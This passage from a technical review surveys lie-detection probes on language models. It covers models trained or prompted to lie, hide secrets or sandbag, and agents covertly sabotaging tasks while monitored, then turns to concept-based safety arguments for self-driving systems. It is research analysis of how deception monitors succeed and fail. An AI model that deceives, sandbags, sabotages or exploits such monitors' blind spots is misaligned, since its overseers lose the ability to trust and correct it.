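|---|---|---|---|---|
| Itself, e.g. whether it is human, when told to convince the user | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Knowing the user's gender, after training to hide it | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| The answer to a hazardous multiple-choice question | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Whether it knows the answer to a hazardous question | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.94 | 0.95 |

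The activations usually contained enough information to separate lies from honest answers, but probes trained on other lies didn't detect it. More complex probes helped only sometimes. On Gemma-2-27B, sparse autoencoder features did about as well as raw activations. Mixing fabrications, omissions and exaggerations in the training data never gave the best result.

The multiple-choice figures may partly reflect bad labels, which would lower even a perfect detector's score. When Cooney and colleagues had another model check this dataset for Llama-3.3-70B, that model disagreed with the answer marked correct in 34% of the examples labelled as lies and 13% of those labelled honest.

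### When a lie and the truth use the same words

An AUROC of 0.13 is stranger than one near 0.5, because it means the probe ranks an honest answer above a lie 87% of the time. Moustafa and colleagues conclude that the model represents inventing a fact and falsely denying knowledge in opposite ways. Al Zami and colleagues offer evidence for a simpler explanation, that the probe may be responding to denials rather than deception. In Llama's version of this dataset, 125 of the 139 lies deny knowing the answer, but only 135 of 2,000 honest replies do. A rule that calls every denial a lie would have an AUROC of 0.916 without using the model's activations. Likewise, a probe that gives denials low scores would have an AUROC far below 0.5, even if it measured nothing about deception.

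The layer also made a large difference. On Llama-3.3-70B, a probe trained on honest and deceptive instructions had an AUROC of 0.109 at layer 20 and 0.936 at layer 40. But even at layer 40, it flagged none of the 139 lies at the 1% threshold.

Al Zami and colleagues kept only the replies that said exactly "I do not know the answer," so that detectors could not rely on differences in wording. This reply was a lie in 78 cases and true in 112. They compared each detector with 1,000 random directions, 97.5% of which scored no higher than 0.733. Their main directions for deceptive role-play had done well on other lies, but here they scored between 0.712 and 0.721, and some random directions scored higher.

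The group then built a direction for knowledge instead of deception. They took 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, such as questions about unrecorded details of real places, and wrote the same denials into the model's replies to both sets. The direction, which was the difference between the average activations for the two sets, had an AUROC of 0.793 on these identical replies. On Mistral it scored 0.840, against 0.755 for the random directions. It barely beat the random directions on Qwen and did not beat them on Gemma, where there were 34 lies to test. The lies and the honest denials still answered different questions, so some of the signal may come from the topic. In the Mistral model trained to hide the user's gender, the direction scored 0.440, so it may detect something like knowing the answer to a quiz question rather than knowing a secret.

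### Does one kind of probe catch every lie?

Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the instructions, the facts, the layer and the choice of tokens. The wording of the honest and deceptive instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in AUROC, and the layer for 2.7%. They then wrote pairs of instructions for specific types of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and lying under pressure, and tested the probes on ten datasets.

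The original instructions gave an average AUROC of 0.689, and the best single alternative gave 0.721. Picking the best probe for each dataset raised the average to 0.797. The gain was largest for known facts in MASK, a dataset in which models have an incentive to lie. Instructions about lying under pressure raised the AUROC there from 0.374 to 0.697. For models told outright to convince someone of a falsehood, the original probe already scored 0.984.

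The 0.797 figure is optimistic because the group chose each winner by its score on the test data, and with 23 candidates, one will often do well by luck. On synthetic data, probes chosen in advance for a known type of deception often beat the original probe, so the gain is probably not all luck. The group recommends that organisations decide which kind of deception worries them and train a probe for it. This is sensible for a known threat, but less helpful for an inspector who doesn't know how a model might deceive.

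Ordinary training may miss a direction that still works across settings. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained a probe to detect deception in Llama-3.1-8B using only role-play scenarios. Its AUROC was 0.706 on reports that concealed insider trading and 0.606 on sandbagging, meaning deliberate underperformance. They then broke the training activations down into their 100 main directions of variation and restricted the probe to a few of them, still fitting its weights to role-play alone. With about 15 well-chosen directions, its AUROC rose to 0.929 on insider trading and 0.832 on sandbagging.

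Choosing those directions required labelled examples from the new setting, so the method isn't usable yet. When a language model instead chose directions by reading the examples at each extreme, the scores were 0.881 and 0.662. The directions that the ordinary probe weighted most heavily transferred badly. Many directions separate honest from deceptive role-play, and the training data doesn't favour the ones that would also work elsewhere.

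*Rift* (2026) makes the more optimistic claim that a detector built on Qwen also worked on two other model families, Phi-3 and SmolLM2, and across languages, even after the honest prompts were padded to the length of the lying ones. This suggests that lies prompted in similar ways have something in common across models. It doesn't show that the same signal would appear when a model lies for a different reason.

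### Role-play

In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) count a model as lying if it says that the Moon landing was staged when a user has told it to play a conspiracy theorist, because this contradicts what the model says as its usual assistant self. They collected 8,916 replies from Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B. In half of the replies, the model was playing one of 15 characters with false beliefs, including an astrologer and a medieval physician.

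In the basic version of the test, all of the false replies and none of the true ones came after a character's instructions, so a probe could succeed just by detecting the instructions. The group therefore made a second version in which the true replies came after the instructions too. Many of the eight existing probes it tested failed, especially in the second version.

Three more tests were designed to find the cause by separating truth from things that usually accompany it. In the first, the instructions asked for an answer in square brackets, and the probe had to compare a correct sum in round brackets with an incorrect one in square brackets. A probe that had learned to detect whether an answer follows instructions would favour the incorrect sum. The second test made the false answer more likely in context, and the third gave the model's character a false private belief that it didn't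 have to express. Every existing probe failed at least one of the three tests. A new linear probe passed all three after training on elementary facts, including some answers that conflicted with the instructions.

Whether a given probe failed here depends on how lying is defined. Cooney and colleagues note that a role-play prompt may lead a model to adopt the false belief sincerely, in which case its reply wouldn't be a lie on their definition. Natarajan and colleagues want detectors to ignore harmless role-play. A detector that flags every fictional astrologer would be a nuisance in many products, but a user who takes the astrologer's advice is still misled.

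### Lies without an instruction

Most of this training data comes from models that were told to deceive. In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, Luikham (2026) compared instructed deception with cases where Llama-3.1-70B deceived because the scenario gave it an incentive. Deception meant either inventing something or leaving out a fact the user needed.

A probe trained on spontaneous deception detected instructed deception with an AUROC of 0.999. Probes trained on instructed deception detected spontaneous deception with an AUROC of at best 0.918, compared with 0.981 for a probe trained on spontaneous deception itself. The directions for the two settings overlapped only partially, with a cosine similarity of 0.52 for inventions and 0.44 for omissions, though this was far above the 0.01 expected by chance. When the probes were also used to classify the type of deception, those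 trained on instructed examples identified only 16% of spontaneous inventions.

Steering showed the opposite pattern. Adding the direction from instructed inventions raised the average invention score on the spontaneous prompts from 6 to 85 out of 100, while the direction from spontaneous inventions raised it only to 46. Instructions may produce a stronger and more explicit signal, which helps with steering but makes it easy for a probe to miss subtler cases. The labels also differed, since the instruction determined them in the instructed setting and another language model judged the replies in the spontaneous one. "Spontaneous" is relative here, because a language model wrote every scenario to tempt the tested model into deceiving.

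### Models trained to lie

When a model lies because of its training, the prompt contains no instruction to lie that a probe could detect. A model organism is a model that researchers have deliberately given a flaw. Cooney and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, trained 13 of them from two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters. Some hid their knowledge of the user's gender, some deliberately answered maths questions wrong when the questions were in English, and others had habits such as fabricating citations. All 13 denied their behaviour when asked about it.

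The group counted a denial as a lie only if the model's written reasoning, which the activation probes didn't use, contradicted it. They compared the results with those for prompted lies about trivia. The table gives median balanced accuracy. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies detected and the share of honest answers classified as honest, and guessing would score 0.5.

| Detector | Prompted lies | Trained lies |
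|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on honest and deceptive instructions | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe that reads the answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Classifier using answers to 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

A language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82 on the trained lies, but this was partly because the group had selected lies that the reasoning revealed.

Training wasn't the only cause of the drop. When the group put the gender secret in the prompt of an ordinary model, the first probe in the table still scored 0.5, so it failed on this kind of secret whether the model was trained or prompted to keep it. The "did you lie?" probe scored 0.85 in that test, which suggests that training made the lies harder for this probe to detect. On trained lies, both probes had an AUROC of 0.75, higher than their balanced accuracies, so they picked up some signal that fell below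 a threshold set on ordinary chat.

### FIBS and the detection of sabotage

The strongest results so far come from Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, who published them in October 2026. They avoid the word "deception" in their definition and look for "knowing falsehoods", statements that a model believes to be false. Misleading but true statements don't count. Their dataset, FIBS, has 163,016 conversations from 28 sources, most of which end with a question about an earlier reply, such as whether it was accurate. This produces four combinations:

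| Earlier reply | Says it was accurate | Label |
|---|---|---|
| True | Yes | honest |
| True | No | falsehood |
| False | Yes | falsehood |
| False | No | honest |

If the four combinations are equally common, neither the truth of the earlier reply nor the word "yes" predicts the label on its own, as with hard and easy towers. Probes therefore can't use the shortcut they had used with denials of knowledge.

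The group tested the probes on AI agents that carried out ordinary computer tasks while secretly pursuing a second, harmful one. After each action, the researchers added a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and wrote the answer themselves, so the agent never told the lie. They scored the activations once with "No" as the answer and once with "Yes", and used the difference to measure how false a denial would be, given what the agent had just done.

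The best probes had an AUROC of 0.987 on the 14 scenarios of SHADE-Arena and 0.980 on BashArena, which has 628 main tasks. The best language models that monitored only the agents' actions scored 0.977 and 0.976. The gap was wider at a 1% false-alarm rate. For the largest Qwen model, with 397 billion parameters, the best probe caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps after sabotage began than a monitor based on Kimi K3, a large Chinese model. The group set the threshold for that rate on the test episodes, so the false-alarm rate could be higher elsewhere. They acknowledge that false alarms may be a problem in practice.

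The probes kept improving with more data, up to the full training set of about 153,000 examples, and larger models were easier to probe. The episodes are long and quite unlike the training data, which makes this a demanding test of sabotage detection. But the agents were explicitly instructed to carry out the hidden task, so the test leaves open whether the probes would detect an agent that turned to sabotage without being told to.

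### The same liars, different scores

Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested seven of Cooney's model organisms and one of their own, and the probes did much better on these. Each model denied having a hidden goal, sometimes falsely and sometimes truthfully. The probes' AUROCs were between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of the eight models, 0.81 and 0.83 for the two with a gender secret, and 0.63 for the one that sandbags in maths.

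The two studies used different questions, so their figures aren't directly comparable. The new probes had far more varied training data, and some could combine information from many layers and tokens. But much of the improvement may come from how the group questioned the models. As a baseline, they compared the probabilities the model gave to the admitting and denying answers. A model that always denies its goal may still give the denial a lower probability when it is false. This baseline had a median AUROC of 0.913 across the eight models, slightly above the 0.908 of their most complex probe. In a lie-detection competition that Al Zami and colleagues describe, the winner of the track that allowed access to activations also used the suspect model's own judgement of its transcript.

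Questioning a model may therefore reveal information that a probe on the original reply misses. But on sabotage, the best probes clearly outperform questioning, so they add something beyond the model's own answer.

### Does a planted flaw resemble a natural one?

A planted flaw can make detection look easier than it is. The hidden trigger dominated the activations of Anthropic's models, but a flaw that developed gradually might not dominate them. Cooney and colleagues trained their models on conversations originally produced with a system prompt, so the models' lies probably still resemble prompted ones. They also did not train any model to evade the detectors, which a developer could do by accident if training penalised whatever a probe flags.

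It can also make detection look harder than it is, if the model isn't lying. A model trained to deny a secret might have learned only to produce the denial, without representing it as false, so a lie detector that found nothing would be correct. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven existing families of model organisms and found little evidence that most of them hold the beliefs they deny. To test whether models believed a secret about the user's gender, they set tasks such as translating a sentence into French, where the verb form depends on the speaker's gender. An earlier model trained to believe that its user was female treated the user as male 23% of the time. Their own models used the trained gender in 60% and 78% of cases.

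Lewis Smith and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that proving a model organism is lying requires some way of showing what it believes, which is already a form of lie detection. The test can therefore include only lies that at least one method can detect. This leaves out the lies that are hardest to detect, which matter most to an inspector.

The maths sandbagger shows how hard it is to interpret a poor score. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that the model doesn't necessarily believe it has a hidden goal when asked, so the AUROC of 0.63 doesn't reflect a flaw in the probe. They report that the score rose to 0.93 once the conversation included an example of the behaviour. That is reasonable evidence, but the example also gives the probe more information. If researchers explain every miss by saying that the model held no such belief, no result could count against the probe.

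One alternative is to use flaws that researchers didn't plant. Some models developed in China give false answers to politically sensitive questions, and Hollinsworth and colleagues tested their probes on these models' answers to 90 such questions. All four kinds of probe had AUROCs of at least 0.98 on every model except the smallest. This is probably the best evidence that the probes work on lies that nobody created for a test. The test still favoured the probes, because the group used only answers that another model had rated clearly truthful or clearly deceptive, and official phrasing could help a probe tell them apart.

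The group's own model organism points to a different problem, which is that probes can miss a hidden goal if they are used only in settings where the model does not act on it. When the system prompt described the user as a business customer, the model steered questions about computer chips towards a fictional company and denied doing so. The probes detected these denials with an AUROC of 0.997. When the prompt described the user as being on the free tier, the model behaved normally, and the probes caught only 2% of its denials of the same goal. The group suggests that in this setting the model, in some sense, does not believe it has the goal.

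## Safety assessment of driving systems

Before release, the developers of a driving system must argue that the whole system is safe enough for the road, whatever its flaws may be. This is a broader task than examining a model organism, which has a flaw that its makers chose. Concept vectors could supply some of the evidence for the safety argument.

### Safety cases and standards

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Engineers often draw it as a tree. The top goal is that the system is safe to operate. It branches into smaller goals, and each branch ends in evidence such as test results. An assessor can then object to a particular step, for instance because the evidence doesn't support the goal above it.

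ISO 26262, the main safety standard for electronics in cars, defines functional safety as the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctions, such as a broken sensor or a programming bug. For software, it relies heavily on code review and on tests that run every part of the code. In an ordinary program, a rule for when to brake is a line that a reviewer can compare with the written requirement. A neural network's code mostly multiplies activations by weights and adds up the results. A reviewer can confirm that this code is correct, but the same code would run a good pedestrian detector and a useless one. The two detectors differ in their millions of weights, which don't correspond to any written requirement. Tests that run every line also prove little, because processing almost any image runs all of them.

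Formally checking software also requires stating exactly what it should do, but nobody can define a pedestrian, for example, in terms of pixels. Schwalbe and Schmid (2019) point out in *Concept Enforcement and Modularization for the ISO 26262 Safety Case* that exact requirements are very difficult to state for complex perception tasks.

A network can also fail when its hardware and code work as designed. Feifel's doctoral thesis, *Inherent Interpretability for Safe Pedestrian Detection with Deep Neural Networks*, defended in December 2025, describes a modern detector that finds a pedestrian directly in front of the car but misses the same person when black and white dots are scattered over the image.

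Two newer standards cover such failures. ISO 21448, from 2022, requires the absence of unreasonable risk from functional insufficiencies, which are the limits of a system that works as built. Developers have to look for these limits and for the conditions that expose them, such as twilight or motion blur, and show that the remaining risk is acceptable. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, applies specifically to AI in road vehicles and requires an assurance argument that covers the data, the development process, testing and operation. It treats a network's inadequate outputs as a source of risk alongside software and hardware faults. Feifel notes that it is still unsettled how to apply ISO 21448 to perception, which leaves developers room to propose new kinds of evidence.

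### From concepts to a safety argument

In *Concept Enforcement and Modularization as Methods for the ISO 26262 Safety Argumentation*, Schwalbe and Schels (2020), then working at the car-parts supplier Continental, proposed a template for a safety argument. One part concerns the process: whether the developers followed ISO 26262. In the rest, which concerns the product, the developers have to show that systematic faults in the network are unlikely and that other safeguards catch those that remain. The table lists the goals that support the claim that faults are unlikely.

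| Goal | Suggested evidence |
|---|---|
| The network performs safely on a representative test set | Systematically chosen test cases |
| It is robust | Checks against small changes to the input |
| It uses the correct concepts and relations | The next two goals together |
| – It uses the essential concepts | Concept vectors, heatmaps, pictures that activate a unit |
| – It reasons sensibly with them | Either of the next two goals |
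| – – It includes domain knowledge | Formal verification of given rules, or training with them |
| – – The rules extracted from it are sensible | Rule extraction and expert judgement |

The goals about concepts exist because tests can't cover every input. A network that recognises speed limits by their digits is easier to trust on a new picture than one that relies on a shortcut. *Concept Embedding Analysis Based Methods for the Safety Assurance* (Schwalbe, 2022), a later doctoral thesis, keeps the same division and matches the goals to three types of error: poor generalisation, lack of robustness and faulty internal logic.

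The argument is sensible in outline, but it needs to show that the network uses the essential concepts, and a concept vector only shows that they can be decoded. Schwalbe and Schels infer from earlier work on concept vectors that networks naturally represent and use concepts, but that work only supports the claim that networks represent them. They also mention directional derivatives as a measure of a concept's contribution. These are better evidence of use, though they have the limits of all sensitivity tests, and an intervention on the layer would be better evidence still.

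Someone also has to decide which concepts are essential. Schwalbe and Schels suggest taking them from the software that generates synthetic traffic scenes, or from networks that already do similar tasks. If many of those networks rely on the same shortcut, though, it could be mistaken for an essential concept. Intuition isn't always reliable either. A network could tell the speed limits 30, 50 and 80 apart perfectly without representing the digit 0, because all three end in it, even though a person might consider that digit essential.

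The strongest evidence for the reasoning goal would be a formal proof that a rule holds for every input in a stated range. But if the rule mentions heads, the proof is about whatever the concept vector for "head" detects. If that vector responds to any round object, the network might provably obey a rule about round objects rather than heads.

When a concept is missing or a rule fails, Schwalbe and Schels propose retraining the network to output the concept and follow the rule, which is much like attaching an auxiliary stethoscope. Retraining may improve the network, but a high concept score afterwards mainly shows that the retraining worked, not that the original task now depends on the concept.

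They also propose cutting the network at a layer with known concepts and verifying the smaller parts separately. If the first part passes on only the concept values, the second part must rely on them. This is the idea behind concept bottlenecks, which later researchers tried in a real car.

### Digits on traffic signs

Schwalbe and Schels tested the first step, finding the concepts, on a small classifier for German traffic signs. It sorted 48-by-48-pixel pictures into 15 classes with 98.2% accuracy. The concepts were the digits on five kinds of speed-limit sign. Schwalbe and Schels started from Net2Vec, which tests for a concept at one position of the activation map at a time, but a single position covered too little of the picture. The lower halves of a 3 and a 5 look the same, so a probe that covers only the lower half can't tell them apart. They used a window of 3 by 4 positions in the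 third convolutional layer, which was large enough to cover a whole digit.

The table gives the overlap between predicted and true areas for the digit 3, measured by intersection over union and averaged over 10 runs. "Pretraining" means first training the probe to detect whether a window contains the digit.

| What the probe's training optimised | With pretraining | Without pretraining |
|---|---|---|
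| Cross-entropy | 0.473 | 0.094 |
| Squared error | 0.423 | 0.025 |
| The overlap itself | 0.264 | 0.325 |

The traffic-sign network was the same throughout, so the range of scores from 0.025 to 0.473 comes from how the researchers fitted the probe. An assessor who saw only the score of 0.025 might conclude that the network has no concept of a 3. The scores also depend on how the overlap was measured, because the researchers first enlarged each predicted position to cover an area. Without this step, the scores in the last row fell to 0.047 and 0.093.

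The high scores are also hard to interpret. In this dataset, the digit 3 appears on only one kind of speed-limit sign, the 30. The network was trained to recognise that class, so a vector for "3" may be little more than a vector for "30 sign". Testing with signs that show the same digit in different numbers would help distinguish the two. The experiment shows that the method can work on a small network, but it is weak evidence that this network recognises individual digits.

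### Body parts near and far

A pedestrian detector has to recognise people at very different distances. If it represented legs only when they are large in the picture, it might notice distant pedestrians too late. Schwalbe (2021), in *Verification of Size Invariance in DNN Activations using Concept Embeddings*, looked for such a bias in how networks represent the concepts of legs, arms, feet, hands and eyes. The networks were two image classifiers, AlexNet and VGG16, and an object detector, Mask R-CNN.

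The photographs were labelled with people's joints but not their distances from the camera. Schwalbe estimated each person's full height in the picture from the lengths between joints, assuming standard body proportions and a real height of 1.7 metres. She could do this for about 46% of the people. She sorted them into "far", "middle" and "close" groups, so that sizes within a group differed by at most a factor of two. She then compared vectors fitted to one group with vectors fitted to everyone.

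Vectors fitted to everyone did about equally well on all three groups, after allowing for the overlap score's heavier penalty for errors on small objects. Vectors fitted to a single group sometimes did worse than these even on that group, which suggests that the networks represent near and distant limbs in partly the same way. In the layers that worked best, the vector for each group had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with the vector for everyone. Schwalbe concluded that the representations are mostly size-invariant.

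The word "mostly" matters here because a cosine similarity of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees, and the vectors for distant people deviated most. The score drops for small objects anyway, which could mask a moderate bias against distant people. The analysis also left out people who take up less than a fifth of the picture's height, and these include the most distant pedestrians. For a safety case, the study rules out a severe bias at medium distances, but only in what a probe can detect. Whether the detector finds distant pedestrians is a separate question that ordinary tests can answer more directly.

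The same vectors can be used to check how concepts relate to one another. Hands were most similar to arms and feet to legs, while eyes differed most from the rest. This is what one would hope for, but the similarity between hands and arms could also arise because they appear next to each other in photographs.

### Rules extracted from a network

To find out how a network reasons with concepts, Rabold, Schwalbe and Schmid (2020), in *Expressive Explanations of DNNs by Combining Concept Analysis with ILP*, extracted rules from networks that tell normal faces from scrambled ones. They fitted concept vectors for eyes, nose and mouth, and used them to locate these parts in 100 pictures close to the network's decision boundary. A program then searched for logical rules about the parts' positions that would reproduce the network's answers. For VGG16, it found that a picture counts as a face if

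- it contains a nose and a mouth,
- the nose is above the mouth, and
- some third part is above the nose.

On 1,998 test pictures, this rule agreed with the network 99.60% of the time. The rules for two other networks agreed 99.05% and 99.75% of the time.

These figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because each network was more than 99% accurate. Any rule that sorts the pictures correctly would therefore agree with the network on about 99% of them, whatever the network computes. The VGG16 rule leaves out the second eye, which makes no difference in this dataset because the eyes are always in the right places when the nose and mouth are. A picture with one eye moved to the chin would be more informative, because the rule would still classify it as a face. If the network didn't, the rule would not describe the network's reasoning. Rabold and colleagues also caution that the network may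 not base its decisions on the concepts they chose.

### Checking a rule while the system runs

The other way to assess reasoning is to start from a rule that people already accept. In *Enabling Verification of Deep Neural Networks in Perception Tasks Using Fuzzy Logic*, Schwalbe, Wirth and Schmid (2022) used the rule "heads and limbs belong to a person". They attached concept vectors for eyes, arms, wrists, legs and ankles to two object detectors, Mask R-CNN and the smaller EfficientDet D1. If a vector detects a leg where the object detector reports no person, the object detector has probably missed somebody.

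The outputs are degrees of confidence, so the group used fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true. Let a be the confidence that a pixel belongs to a body part and b the confidence that it belongs to a person. In one of the versions they tested,

truth of the rule = 1 − a + ab, and alarm = 1 − truth = a(1 − b).

If a is 0.9 and b is 0.2, the alarm is 0.9 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.72. If the detector is also confident that there is a person, with b = 0.95, the alarm falls to 0.045. The calculation doesn't require knowing the correct answers, so it could run in a moving car.

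For single pixels, the alarms detected missed people with an AUROC of about 0.83 for Mask R-CNN and 0.85 for EfficientDet. For whole pictures, which matter more for deciding when to intervene, the best AUROCs were 0.63 and 0.70. Schwalbe and colleagues say that a single rule can reveal a substantial share of errors. For EfficientDet, one threshold caught at least 98% of the faulty pictures, with at least 60% of alarms correct. Raising an alarm on every picture would catch all the faulty ones, and the share of correct alarms would equal the share of faulty pictures. With an AUROC of 0.70, the monitor was probably not much better than this at the threshold that caught 98%. At a stricter threshold, at least 95% of alarms were correct, but the monitor caught only about a tenth of the faulty pictures.

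Some of the weakness comes from the concept vectors. Their overlap with the true areas ranged from 0.12 (wrists) to 0.42 (eyes) for Mask R-CNN, and from 0.06 (ankles) to 0.30 (eyes) for EfficientDet. The rule also has a more basic limit, because it compares the network only with itself. If a pedestrian isn't represented in the layer where the vectors are applied, the rule finds no body parts and raises no alarm, and these may well be the most dangerous misses.

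The method seems more useful for engineers looking for weaknesses. In the pictures that broke the rule most severely, the group found that EfficientDet missed people whose faces were only slightly hidden. Mask R-CNN sometimes drew too small a box around people whose visible parts were separated by an object in front of them. Engineers could use both findings to choose pictures to add to the training data. The group also warns that rules about anatomy can be unfair because they rely on assumptions about what bodies look like.

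Ordinary adversarial attacks search for a tiny change to a picture that alters the network's answer. In *Attack logics, not outputs*, Dankworth and Schwalbe (2025) propose searching instead for a change that makes the network break a rule about concepts, so that developers can use the results to make the network more robust.

### Detectors built around body parts

While all these studies add concepts to a finished network, Feifel builds a pedestrian detector around them. Training pulls the activations for each body part towards a vector for that part and pushes activations for different parts apart. The detector then recognises parts by comparing activations with these vectors. Feifel trained it on labelled synthetic images and unlabelled real ones, and reports that it adapted successfully to real scenes.

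Because the concepts are part of how the detector reaches an answer, it is more plausible that the detector uses them. But similarity to the vector for "head" is meaningful only to the extent that the vector represents heads, so an assessor would still have to check what else resembles it. Feifel also argues that the evidence should reflect how dangerous each error is. Missing a person crossing in front of the car is far worse than missing someone on a distant bench, but an average score gives both errors equal weight.

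### A concept bottleneck in a driving planner

Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2026) put a concept bottleneck into a planner, the part of a self-driving system that decides where to go. Their paper, *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, appeared in *Nature* in September 2026. The group came from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Harvard and Motional, which develops self-driving cars.

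The original planner receives a list of nearby objects from the perception system and generates 146 possible paths. It turns each path, together with the scene, into an activation zᵢ. A final layer R gives each activation a reward for how closely the path resembles human driving. The planner learned this from 80 hours of examples. The car follows the path with the highest reward.

The Concept-Wrapper Network, or CW-Net, replaces that last layer with two new parts:

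- original planner: rᵢ = R(zᵢ)
- with CW-Net: cᵢ = C(zᵢ), then rᵢ′ = R′(cᵢ)

C is a classifier that outputs values for 8 or 10 concepts, depending on the version, such as "close to another vehicle" or "approaching stopped vehicle". R′ is a new reward layer that receives only these values. The group froze the rest of the planner and jointly trained C to predict the concept labels and R′ to choose the same path as the original planner. In simulation, every measure of driving performance stayed within 1% of the original. A screen in the car showed the concept values for the chosen path as percentages.

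Kenny and colleagues call the explanations causally faithful because the reward layer has no other source of information. Explanations from an ordinary probe aren't guaranteed to be causally faithful.

The classifier often identified concepts incorrectly. On held-out scenes, the *Nature* version reports a mean accuracy of 54%. The classifier found about three quarters of the cases in which a concept applied (77% recall), but when it reported a concept, it was right less than a quarter of the time (23% precision). The F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, averaged 0.31. It was 0.82 for driving slowly and near zero for "close to cyclist". These figures are hard to reconcile with the claim in MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* that the large training set lets CW-Net identify concepts accurately in a wide range of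 settings.

### Three surprises on the test track

The group tested CW-Net in a real car on a private track, with a safety driver. The *Nature* version describes three situations in which the driver's first explanation of the car's behaviour was wrong.

In the first, the car kept stopping just before a passenger pick-up and drop-off zone. The driver thought the zone was the reason, but the screen showed a high value for "close to another vehicle", and there were parked cars nearby. When the driver moved the car away from them, the value fell and the car drove on. This is good evidence that the parked cars mattered, but not evidence for the bottleneck, because this test used a different design. The concept classifier ran beside the original reward layer and did not influence the choice of path, which makes it an ordinary probe. The group acknowledges that this design may be less faithful.

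In the second case, the car repeatedly stopped beside a traffic cone. The driver blamed the cone, but the value for "approaching stopped vehicle" had risen just before the car braked, although no vehicle was there. When the team removed the cone, the car still stopped in the same place, with a similar rise in that value. This rules out the cone but doesn't fully establish that the false "stopped vehicle" caused the stop, since something else at that spot could have changed several concept values at once. A more direct test would be to lower this one value inside CW-Net and see whether the car kept going.

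The third case is the most important for safety. The car stopped for a cyclist every time, so the driver had reason to trust it, but the value for "close to cyclist" stayed below 1%. After noticing this, the driver began switching on self-driving at lower speeds. The team later found that the planner had never been set up to receive information about cyclists. It had chosen paths that would have hit the cyclist, and an emergency braking system had stopped the car each time.

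The driver was right to be cautious, but the low value alone didn't justify the conclusion. With an F1 score near zero, the classifier would probably have shown a low value even if the planner had taken cyclists into account. Kenny and colleagues argue that inaccurate concepts are often especially useful because they reveal what the planner can't distinguish. That holds only when the fault is in the planner, not the classifier (the attribution problem). Here, inspecting the planner's inputs settled which was at fault. This is conventional engineering, and a review before the test could have found the missing input without concept vectors. The emergency brake protected the cyclist, and it is one of the safeguards that Schwalbe and Schels's template requires for faults that remain.

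### Effects on people's understanding

The preprint and the *Nature* version report different studies of whether such explanations help people. In the preprint, *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2024) showed 120 people online a simulation of the three track situations. One group saw CW-Net's explanations and a control group saw generic ones. The first group agreed less with the driver's wrong first guess, with an average rating of 3.37 compared with 5.46 in the control group. The difference was 1.58 standard deviations, a very large effect.

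The *Nature* version replaces this with two other studies. In one, 9 drivers and engineers from Motional and 30 members of the public watched recordings of the three situations, first without and then with the explanations. Each time, they chose a reason for the car's behaviour, said how confident they were, and predicted what the car would do if something changed. Understanding improved for 8 of the 9 experts and 27 of the 30 others, and people whose understanding improved tended to make better predictions. The measure was fairly generous, because it also counted people as improved if they kept the wrong answer but became less confident. The study also used only situations in which the explanation was known to correct a mistake. With a precision of 23%, the concept on the screen must be wrong in many other situations, and testing those would show whether people can tell when to distrust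 it.

The second study used recordings from public roads in Las Vegas. Of the 99 people in the final analysis, 51 saw concept values and 48 saw only speed and steering. When the car's behaviour was surprising, those who saw the concepts did better on questions about what the car was taking into account (by 1.29 standard deviations), why it acted as it did (1.00) and what it would do next (0.61).

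When the car behaved unsurprisingly, people who saw the concepts scored about half a standard deviation lower on questions about why it acted as it did. This drop was nearly as large as the improvement in prediction for surprising events. Kenny and colleagues conclude that the explanations did no harm for unsurprising behaviour, since the differences were not significant after correction for multiple tests. That conclusion is too confident, because a larger study might well find that the explanations make routine driving harder to understand.

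For safety, a person drove the car during the public-road recordings while CW-Net ran in the background. The researchers selected moments when the human's driving resembled what the planner had done on the track. The concept values therefore didn't cause the behaviour that people were asked to explain. The study shows that people can learn from the display, but not whether the display gives the real reason for what the car does.

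### What the explanation is faithful to

CW-Net's explanations describe the planner with the new layers, not the original one. The two performed almost equally well on average, but they could still choose the same path for different reasons, or behave differently in rare situations that hardly affect the average. This matters a great deal if an assessor uses CW-Net to approve the original planner, but not much if the company deploys the version with CW-Net, because the explanations then describe the system in use.

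The guarantee also applies only to the concept values, not to their names. If the value called "close to another vehicle" makes the car stop, that number certainly affected the decision, but it may also reflect something else. There is reason to suspect this here because the labels, as the group describes them, apply to the scene as a whole, such as being near a cyclist. A classifier that predicted such labels perfectly would give all 146 paths in a scene the same values, and the reward layer couldn't choose between them. The choice must therefore depend on differences between paths that the concept names don't describe.

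Even an accurate concept with a high value may have nothing to do with the decision. Suppose the reward is simply the sum of two concept values:

| Path | Close to another vehicle | Approaching stopped vehicle | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.1 |
| Stop | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.3 |

A car stops, and its screen shows 90% for "close to another vehicle" and 40% for "approaching stopped vehicle". The first score is the same for the chosen path and the next best one, so it did not affect the choice, but a driver would naturally take it as the reason for stopping. Showing how the scores differ between the two paths would avoid this mistake.

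The bottleneck makes one part of a safety case easier, because the new reward layer receives only 8 or 10 numbers and engineers can check its responses far more thoroughly than they could check the original planner. But a proof that the car always brakes when the value for "close to cyclist" is high would be of little use with a classifier that almost never recognises cyclists.

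## Audits of language models before release

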